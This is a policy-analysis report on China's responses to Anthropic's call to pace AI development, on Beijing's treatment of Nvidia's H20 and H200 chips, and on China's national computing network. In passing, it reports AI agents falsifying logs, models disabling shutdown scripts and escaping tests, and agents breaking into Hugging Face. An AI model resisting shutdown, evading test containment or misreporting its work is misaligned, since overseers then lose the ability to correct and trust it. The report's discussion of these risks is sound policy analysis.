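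Reports differ on what China's commerce ministry was responding to. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, writes that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that Washington seeks "technological hegemony in AI". The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes similar remarks as a reply to three US security agencies, which had a few days earlier accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The second account is more likely, because the ministry handles trade disputes and was defending distillation as common practice. Its remarks are therefore poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about slowing AI development.

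State media were harsher. The nationalist newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to exclude China from global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. That charge is inaccurate, because Amodei wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China. The editorial writers did not deny the danger of losing control of AI, but argued that shutting China out would increase it.

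The paper also interviewed researchers for the article, which is reprinted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is. Of all the replies, his came closest to calling the risk exaggerated. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

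The *China Daily* editorial accused the American companies of trying to hold China back, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial's comparison of the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison was fairer than the Global Times complaint, because Altman and Musk had endorsed coordination among American firms before anyone had asked a Chinese one. The editorial also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

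Eric Xu of Huawei answered differently at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. He said American developers' far greater computing power may let them perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel those risks too, he said, though he also wanted a balance between development and risk management. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agrees with his premise.

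Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from that premise. A company that expects AI to become dangerous at a higher level of ability can prepare its tests before reaching that level, and Chinese researchers have already seen agents falsify logs in their own experiments. Xu also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, Huawei is the main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and cannot make enough to meet demand. He was speaking for a company, and no official repeated his advice in the replies above.

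### Competition policy or safety plan

Most of these critics argue that a pause which keeps the leader ahead is really competition policy. This argument is strong against the chip measures. In the example above, American companies would stop slowing down when China caught up, while the controls would be there to keep China from catching up. Chinese companies would lose access to chips however carefully they behaved. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on frontier safety means if Washington also restricts its computing power.

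Anthropic's earlier writing also supports the Chinese reading. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic urged Washington to act against chip smuggling and distillation so that America could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. The paper came out two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so Anthropic wanted the lead before the break-in gave it a reason to want more time. It also argued that a large lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the lead was a goal in itself.

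American politics made the plan look worse to Beijing. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a Bloomberg report, notes that Trump and Amodei disagreed about slowing down but agreed on preventing China from catching up. Trump has been willing to sell China some chips, but the measures against China were still more likely to become policy than the slowdown was.

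The argument is much weaker against the rest of the plan. Embedded evaluators constrain Anthropic before anyone else, and a company that only wanted to beat its rivals would be unlikely to offer to slow down. A commercial motive also doesn't make the warning false. Two days after the essay, TC260 published its own account of models that disable shutdown scripts and break out of tests.

Some American writers doubt that the slowdown and the chip measures need to go together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, the Americans could slow down for longer than their lead suggests, and the case for tying the slowdown to tighter controls is weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming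 American lead by acting against Taiwan or the American AI industry before the lead became permanent. That would defeat the plan's purpose of buying time for safety.

Other proposals give China a larger role. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to develop joint guidelines and ways of verifying them. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* also proposes that the two governments discuss pacing directly. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an offer.

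### What Beijing gains by saying no

Beijing had almost nothing to lose by refusing. Trump had already played down calls for a slowdown on 13 September, the day before Guo's first reply, so China had no American offer to accept. If American companies slowed down anyway, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his plan.

Dismissing the essay as a Cold War plan also helps Beijing attack chip controls and the distillation accusations, and shifts attention from what Chinese laboratories are doing. Officials can present themselves as defenders of the United Nations and poorer countries without accepting any limit on their own companies. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise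 after years of narrowing the gap. On this view, China would have rejected a pause shaped by American companies even without the chip measures.

China's commercial position gives it another reason. About 70% of the models on Hugging Face that developers adapt from an existing model now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. If outside evaluators had to confirm each model's safety before release, Chinese companies would find it harder to keep up the frequent open releases that won them this position.

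### How far Chinese concern goes

Amodei assumes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks" that American companies are carefully preventing. Alignment risk is the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence for this assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, had collected evidence against it two months earlier.

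MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The scientists go further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

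MIRI chose these quotations to show willingness, so they are not evidence of how common such views are. The officials were mostly addressing foreigners, and the starkest warnings come from scientists who cannot give orders to companies. But Chinese concern about losing control of AI predates Amodei's essay by years, so Beijing did not invent it to answer him. Xiao Qian is also quoted in the collection, arguing in April 2025 that the two countries should rebuild trust to address "the existential risks of AI", so her suspicion of Anthropic's motives in September did not come from doubting the danger.

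China's leaders have given the subject less attention than experts have. At the World Internet Conference of November 2025, which the CAC organises, an expert group led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University proposed international emergency procedures that included suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. AI Safety in China reported that official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Xi gave the subject more attention in a speech the following July, but he called for better safeguards, not limits on development.

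The clearest Chinese ranking of AI risks is in a report that CAICT published in November 2025. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they do limited damage but happen often and involve mature technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, is a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

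Concordia AI, which Brian Tse heads, contrasts this with the effort CAICT put into studying cyberattacks. In its tests of coding models, beginners got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. A ranking of this kind suits dangers that officials can handle as they appear, but it is less suited to loss of control, because safety researchers may need years to prepare and cannot start after it happens.

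CAICT made this judgement eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under its scheme, severe and likely risks that already occur in current systems have high priority. The risk of a superintelligent system seizing power would presumably keep its ranking. But models that escape from tests or resist shutdown now exist, so by CAICT's reasoning the risks they pose should rank higher.

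The September replies best fit Kendra Schaefer's argument on the Trivium podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI likewise sees "more common ground than people might assume", because TC260's latest Framework covers agents, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. But Amodei thinks speed itself is dangerous because safety research needs time to catch up, while Chinese officials expect rules, monitoring and emergency plans to make rapid development safe.

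Institutional evidence supports the sceptics. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad rather than testing models. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, but the legislature does not treat a comprehensive AI law as urgent. That lack of urgency is weaker evidence than it would be in a country where officials need a specific law to act, because Beijing restricted OpenClaw within weeks without one. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that neither government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

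### Conduct that would tell the readings apart

Decisions that require Beijing to give up something it values are better evidence that it is worried about frontier AI than more speeches and framework documents, which a government that only wants to look responsible would also produce.

| What to watch | Would suggest serious concern | Would suggest other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's ranking | Escape from tests and resistance to shutdown become high priorities | All loss of control stays at medium to low |
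| CAICT's frontier tests | It publishes results on deception and control for named Chinese models | It publishes only results on coding errors and false answers |
| Model releases | Regulators delay a strong model because of such a test | Regulators delay models only over political content or trade secrets |
| The law | Safety duties cover models that companies use only internally | Duties still begin when the public gets access |
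| Talks with Washington | China accepts some checks on its laboratories while chip controls continue | Every safety measure waits for concessions on chips |

The row on talks is the weakest test, because a government that feared AI might still insist on getting chips first as a bargaining tactic. Release decisions are better evidence, but only if regulators explain them, because Beijing could also hold back a model to protect Chinese technology.

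Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing open-weight models. Judging by Beijing's handling of COVID-19, she expects it to respond to a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory by suddenly halting releases and not sharing what happened. Foreign governments might then mistake a reaction to real danger for another move in the competition over technology.

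## Foreign AI chips treated as a security risk: Nvidia's H20 and H200

When China attacked Amodei's call for tighter chip controls in September 2026, Chinese regulators had already spent more than a year turning away American chips that the United States was willing to sell. The first was Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China to stay within American limits. Within weeks of the US decision in July 2025 to let sales resume, Chinese agencies were warning that the H20 might be a security risk.

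### The summons of July 2025

The Ministry of State Security raised the subject first, warning in a public notice that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain "backdoors" that the maker had built in on purpose. Through these, a manufacturer could remotely switch on a microphone, or collect data and have it sent back. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) dates the notice to 21 July. *H20 Hate From Official China*, by Schneider and Zhang, gives 15 July but also places the notice a week after the news that H20 sales could resume, which fits 21 July better.

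On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The CAC asserted that serious security problems had been exposed in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely.

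The CAC cited no test of an actual H20. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, links the CAC's claim about experts to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist. Foster had told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it, and independent experts agreed. For shutdown, however, he was only planning a bill under which regulators would write rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. If Foster was the CAC's source, the regulator reported a proposed shutdown function as ready.

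### How a chip could report its location, or be switched off

Chinese officials usually mention tracking and shutdown together, but the two raise different dangers. Tracking requires a chip to send out its location, while shutdown requires it to receive an instruction or depend on a permission that can lapse.

The most discussed form of location check uses the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If the chip is licensed for Singapore and the landmark is there, a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres. If a smuggler has moved it to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, no reply can arrive in under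 38 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look farther away. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because another machine in Singapore could then reply in the chip's place. It also can't locate a chip that its owner never connects to a network, although the lack of replies would itself be suspicious.

There are two ways to build a shutdown function. The chip can shut down when it receives a signed command, which an owner could block by cutting the network connection. Or it can require a new licence every few weeks and stop working without one, so cutting the connection would eventually disable it. The second design would worry a hospital or a power company more, because a foreign government could stop the machines by letting the licences lapse. Either design would need the same kind of secure key as the location check, which is probably why Chinese officials see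 a chip that can be tracked as close to one that can be disabled.

The proposals in Congress mostly concern chips' location. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. The department would also have had to study "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that buyers had acquired illicitly, and whether such methods would create new vulnerabilities. The bill comes no closer to remote disabling than this study, though the department could later require whatever mechanisms it judged appropriate.

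Later drafts of the Chip Security Act were less strict. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site and certifications by American-run operators as alternatives to the ping. By March 2026, a House committee had extended the deadline to a year (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), and any one of the listed methods would satisfy the requirement. An exporter could comply by sending someone to count servers, without adding anything to the chip.

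### Nvidia's answers, and the evidence in public

Nvidia gave its fullest public answer in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips have any of the three and argued that nobody should build them, because a hidden control creates a single point of failure that hackers can find. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, and the serious flaws researchers soon found in it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a similar case against Cotton's bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already have temperature and power reporting, and that prototype location checks already run on Nvidia's H100.

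Nvidia's denial covers hardware, but the company has since offered tracking through software. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, which TechSpot said could pinpoint where each chip is operating but could not disable it. Customers install the program themselves and can read its source code. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Foster says the company's representatives called the bill's tracking measures feasible in technical discussions ("yeah, of course we can do this"), while Nvidia's trade association was calling them "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry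 Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment.

The best evidence for Beijing's suspicions came from the US government rather than from Nvidia. In August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had been secretly placing trackers in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smugglers. The trackers show that US agencies will tamper with hardware on its way to a buyer without telling the buyer, which is roughly what the Ministry of State Security had warned of, but they don't show that the H20 itself contains a backdoor.

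The state-run *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, The Sun Malaysia reported. A seller can open its designs to auditors, but no seller can prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, then listed places where a backdoor could be, such as the firmware that starts the chip or an update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Backdoors in these places are possible in principle, in Chinese chips as well as American ones, but the account did not report that anyone had found one.

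### The legal tools and the Micron precedent

A summons is a mild measure. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law does not usually count it as a penalty, and that Nvidia faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) under the Cybersecurity Law. The three laws the CAC cited also fit the case poorly, because their summons clauses are written for companies that run networks or process data, and Nvidia had sold a component. The serious threat was the cybersecurity review that could follow.

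China set up its cybersecurity review system in 2020. A review can begin when a company applies or when one of 13 ministries believes a product may affect national security. Companies holding data on more than a million users must apply before listing abroad. When a ministry raises the concern, the review office needs approval from the Party's cyberspace commission to begin. If a product fails the review, operators of critical information infrastructure must stop buying it.

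Chinese companies considering an H20 in the summer of 2025 knew the precedent of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The CAC announced a review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that it had failed, without publishing the technical details. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains. Other companies became wary too, and Micron lost enough sales that the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader raised the matter with Beijing. A decision that formally binds a limited group can therefore close much of a market in under two months.

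Beijing did not need to go that far against Nvidia because it had quieter measures available. No public text exists for the ones that seem to have cost Nvidia the most.

| Tool | What it does | Example | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons | Makes a company explain itself | H20, July 2025 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity review | Bars a product from critical infrastructure | Micron, 2023 | The result, without the evidence |
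| Guidance to buyers | Discourages purchases | H20, August 2025 | No |
| Procurement rule | Tells state-funded projects what to buy | Foreign AI chips, November 2025 | No |
| Import approval and customs checks | Hold chips at the border | H200, 2026 | No |

Unpublished instructions are easy to loosen, and they give a foreign company no decision to appeal. With no published text, outsiders also have to rely on journalists' unnamed sources for the most important facts in this case.

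### From one chip to a general rule

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work by either state enterprises or private firms. Nvidia soon stopped producing the chip. About 700,000 chips were left idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

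In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. That week the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law over its earlier acquisition of Mellanox, a network-equipment maker. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports.

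The broadest measure came to light on 5 November 2025, when Reuters reported that officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. The measure covered all foreign AI chips, no longer just those subject to specific allegations, and applied to ordinary computing centres as well as confidential offices.

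A year later many public bodies were apparently still buying. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures, which found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia processors. The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes plans and signed contracts as well as finished installations, so it overstates how many chips had arrived. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, found that a leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency had lent 90 million yuan in late 2025 to a company that listed a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Washington has never allowed those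 chips into China without a licence.

### The H200: Washington says yes, Beijing says not many

In December 2025 Donald Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% fee. Officials in Beijing held emergency meetings. The planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One idea was to make companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, but as of 22 December Beijing had approved none (Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)).

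Washington published its own strict terms in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, buyers had to pass screening, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips before export. The testing rule meant that chips made in Taiwan would pass through American territory before reaching China, which was unlikely to reassure Chinese security officials who had read about the secret trackers.

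In mid-January Reuters reported that customs officers had orders not to admit the H200. Two weeks later it reported that the government had cleared a first batch, but large deliveries did not follow. In July The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of the chips to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

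By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but they plainly wanted more. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server was being offered in mainland China for over 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

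On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The halt looks more like an American decision, or Nvidia's anticipation of one, than a Chinese one. A stockpile of 600,000 chips that customers could not import might also explain it, but Beijing had been rationing the H200 for months while Nvidia went on selling. The mood in Washington, however, had changed in November. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia and had lobbied hardest for the sales, had just lost his post over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspected of helping Chinese intelligence, though he was back within two weeks. The day before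 Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centres.

### Bargaining, protection or fear

Schneider and Zhang argued in August 2025 that Beijing's campaign against the H20 had several motives because several ministries were behind it. Events since then provide a rough test of this argument.

Bargaining explains China's response to the H20 in the first summer well. If Chinese diplomats had welcomed the chip, Washington could have asked for something in return. By treating it as suspect and outdated, they could hold out for things they wanted more, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment. The commerce ministry flatly denied that China had asked for the H20. The response to the H200 is harder to explain this way, because a government that turned down a weak chip to get a better one would be expected to take the better one, and Beijing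 let in only small quantities. It may have been waiting for equipment, which Washington never offered. When a journalist asked in November 2026 whether China was in talks to buy less advanced American chips, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*).

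A wish to protect domestic chipmakers fits more of the details than fear of sabotage does. Yuyuan Tantian called the H20 unsafe, but it also complained that the chip was inefficient and too weak to train models with a trillion parameters, which has nothing to do with sabotage. The idea of tying H200 purchases to purchases of domestic chips is industrial policy. The distinction between training and inference is too, because chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon can already do much of the inference work. American officials made protection easier to justify by saying openly that selling the H20 would help to hold back Huawei.

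The restrictions hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, the Financial Times reported, and a data centre operator told the newspaper that buying H20s had become "politically incorrect". Domestic producers still could not meet demand in late 2026, according to Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Beijing released some H200s for training, the use in which Chinese chips lagged most, which a purely protectionist government might not have done. Schneider and Zhang had predicted much the same response if Chinese developers began to fall behind.

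The remaining explanation is fear of sabotage, the only motive the CAC has stated. The August 2025 guidance supports it, since officials applied the most pressure where a compromised chip would do the most harm, but the quotas do not. If an H200 could leak data or carry a hidden switch, limiting a company to 10,000 of them would offer no protection, because a spy would need only one compromised cluster. A regulator that believed this would also be unlikely to let the same firms order millions of other Nvidia cards, unless it intended to stop those at the border too.

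According to a New York Times report relayed in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Çin yapay zeka çiplerinin peşine mi düştü?*, the state security ministry spent at least two years covertly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips despite American controls, through a team that reported directly to Chen Yixin. If that is right, the ministry was warning the public about foreign chips while helping to bring them in. This would make sense if it wants Chinese chips in confidential offices and the best available chips in laboratories, but not if it believes Nvidia's chips are dangerous everywhere.

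A quota does make sense as protection against dependence. A company can survive losing American chips, whether to a hidden switch, an export ban or a supplier that stops shipping, if they run a tenth of its services but not if they run nine-tenths. The US government changed its policy on both chips in 2025, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200. Firms that had planned to use the H200 for inference had to revise their plans, the analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times. For these firms, Chinese officials' caution proved justified, although they lost their supply without any use of a backdoor.

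The allegation about the chips themselves may soon be better founded. On 3 December 2026 the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Monitoring inventory through inspections would not require changes to the chips. But if the department chose location tracking, any advanced chip that Washington licensed for China would carry the tracking function that the CAC questioned Nvidia about in 2025.

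## Building a national supply of computing power

Beijing can realistically ration Nvidia's chips only if Chinese companies have alternatives. The government therefore wants China to make more chips at home and to use the chips already in the country more efficiently. Its planners now treat computing power, like water and electricity, as infrastructure that the state plans and companies mostly pay for.

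### Computing power in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, against six in the plan before it, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, in DigiChina's forum. A five-year plan tells officials what to pursue, but a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The English translation by Euclera covers computing power in several chapters:

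- **Infrastructure.** After sections on energy and water, planners promise a "nationwide integrated computing network", with a platform to monitor and schedule capacity and common standards for pooling it.
- **Key technologies.** They promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other weak links. A box on AI adds high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them.
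- **Supply.** They want larger clusters at national hubs, government purchases of computing services, lower costs for small companies, and an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software.

The government has not committed to building the largest clusters. For "ultra-large-scale" clusters, the Chinese text printed in the provincial newspaper 湖北日报 (2026) uses the verb *lunzheng* (论证), which means to examine the case for a project before deciding on it.

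Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that the new Plan is much more explicit than the last about breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. Mei Danowski of the research group Natto Thoughts notes that the Plan also calls for security assessments of cloud services and, for the first time, for backup and disaster-recovery systems. Planners thus worry about losing service as well as falling behind.

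Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026 that "computing power is a matter of national security" because a shortage would hold back the AI industry, manufacturing and national defence (Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). Liu concedes that China is still catching up in advanced chips and faces a foreign blockade, so it cannot rely on better chips as the West does. He proposes connecting many weaker computing centres instead.

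### East Data, West Computing

The government launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme in February 2022 to use the western provinces' spare land, wind and sunshine. The programme has created eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. In April 2026 the Politburo named the computing network as one of "six networks" for state-led construction, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics.

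Cheap power is the main reason to build computing centres in western China. On the edge of the Tengger Desert in Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar plant feeds nearby computing parks over four dedicated lines. Wang Kun of China Mobile puts the saving at about 100 million yuan ($15 million) a year compared with the eastern coast, according to a Xinhua feature in 贵阳日报 (2026), a newspaper in the southwestern city of Guiyang. China's computing centres used almost twice as much electricity in 2025 as the Three Gorges dam generates in a year.

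Official figures put China's capacity for AI work at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. By the end of September, capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported from a conference in Wuhan. That equals about 2.6 million chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If they could all work together at full speed, they would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOPs in under 11 hours.

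China's AI chips can't all be used together to train one model, because they sit in hundreds of separate buildings and belong to different owners. The country's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to the largest model it could train. It is a better guide to how many people could use AI at once, since different data centers can answer different users.

Signals now travel between any two of the eight hubs within about 20 milliseconds, according to 环球网, a state-media site. Someone in Shanghai who asks a chatbot a question would not notice that delay. Factory robots and self-driving cars need faster replies, so the Plan also lets regions with suitable conditions expand local capacity "moderately".

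### How the network pools and schedules capacity

Local governments and companies built most of China's computing centres for their own regions, to different standards. The result, in the official phrase, was "computing silos", where one centre turns customers away while another stands half empty. The industry ministry, MIIT, is connecting them through one national node, with regional and industry nodes below it. A Shanghai city notice (2026) on the industry nodes sets out the shared rules, under which a job might pass through the system like this:

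1. **Registration.** A data centre in Gansu offers spare chips for rent and receives a unique identity code for them from the national node.
2. **Connection.** It links its systems to the platform through a standard interface, so that the platform can show what it has.
3. **Matching.** A drug company in Beijing asks for a certain amount of computing for a week. The platform compares price, chip type and distance, and finds the Gansu centre.
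4. **Transfer and payment.** The company sends its data over a fast link, the centre runs the job and returns the result, and the two settle under common trading rules.

Providers already pool computing power on a smaller scale. At a data centre near Chengdu, when a technology company urgently needs to train a model, staff assign the job to idle chips elsewhere in the country. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Xinhua that such scheduling had raised use of the whole network's resources from under 50% to full load. Full load is probably a peak, since few large systems stay completely full and Cao's company helps run the network.

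Training one model across several sites is much harder than sending whole jobs to idle sites, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it. If two sites jointly train a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one complete exchange is two terabytes and takes 40 seconds over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link. Engineers can add links, compress the data or exchange it less often, but these measures either cost money or reduce the quality of training.

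Lost data adds to the problem. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to nothing. Better networks are the remedy, and he cites Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. These tests do not settle whether China could train its largest models this way, because the difficulty grows with the size of the model and the number of chips.

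The share of the country's computing capacity that the network can already direct varies by platform. A national monitoring and scheduling platform is connected to about 70% of AI computing resources, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). But the national service platform for the "computing internet", where customers find capacity to rent, had gathered only 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, about 14% of the total. Officials therefore appear to know where most of the chips are but can offer outsiders only a small part of that capacity.

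MIIT's action plan on computing interconnection aims to connect public computing power, meaning capacity that providers sell to others, across the country by 2028. In November 2026 MIIT, the CAC and the planning commission (NDRC) also called for a "unified" national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, and for more clusters of over 10,000 chips (Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks*). This suggests the agencies did not think they had a unified platform yet.

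Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering says that using computing power should be "as convenient as using electricity". Jing Chunmei and colleagues (2026) compared the computing network with China's power and telecoms grids and concluded that it cannot simply copy them, partly because standards have not converged and because users can move computing tasks to another place or time. Computing power is also less interchangeable than electricity, since a program written for Nvidia's chips may not run on Huawei's.

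### Funds, vouchers and cheap power

Companies will pay for most of the network. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This averages about 800 billion yuan a year, ten times what the internet company Tencent invested in 2025. The forecast combines private and state spending, so it should not be read as a subsidy. The state chooses projects and makes them easier to finance. On 2 September the NDRC told ministries and local governments to draw up lists of projects faster and share them with banks (NDRC (2026)).

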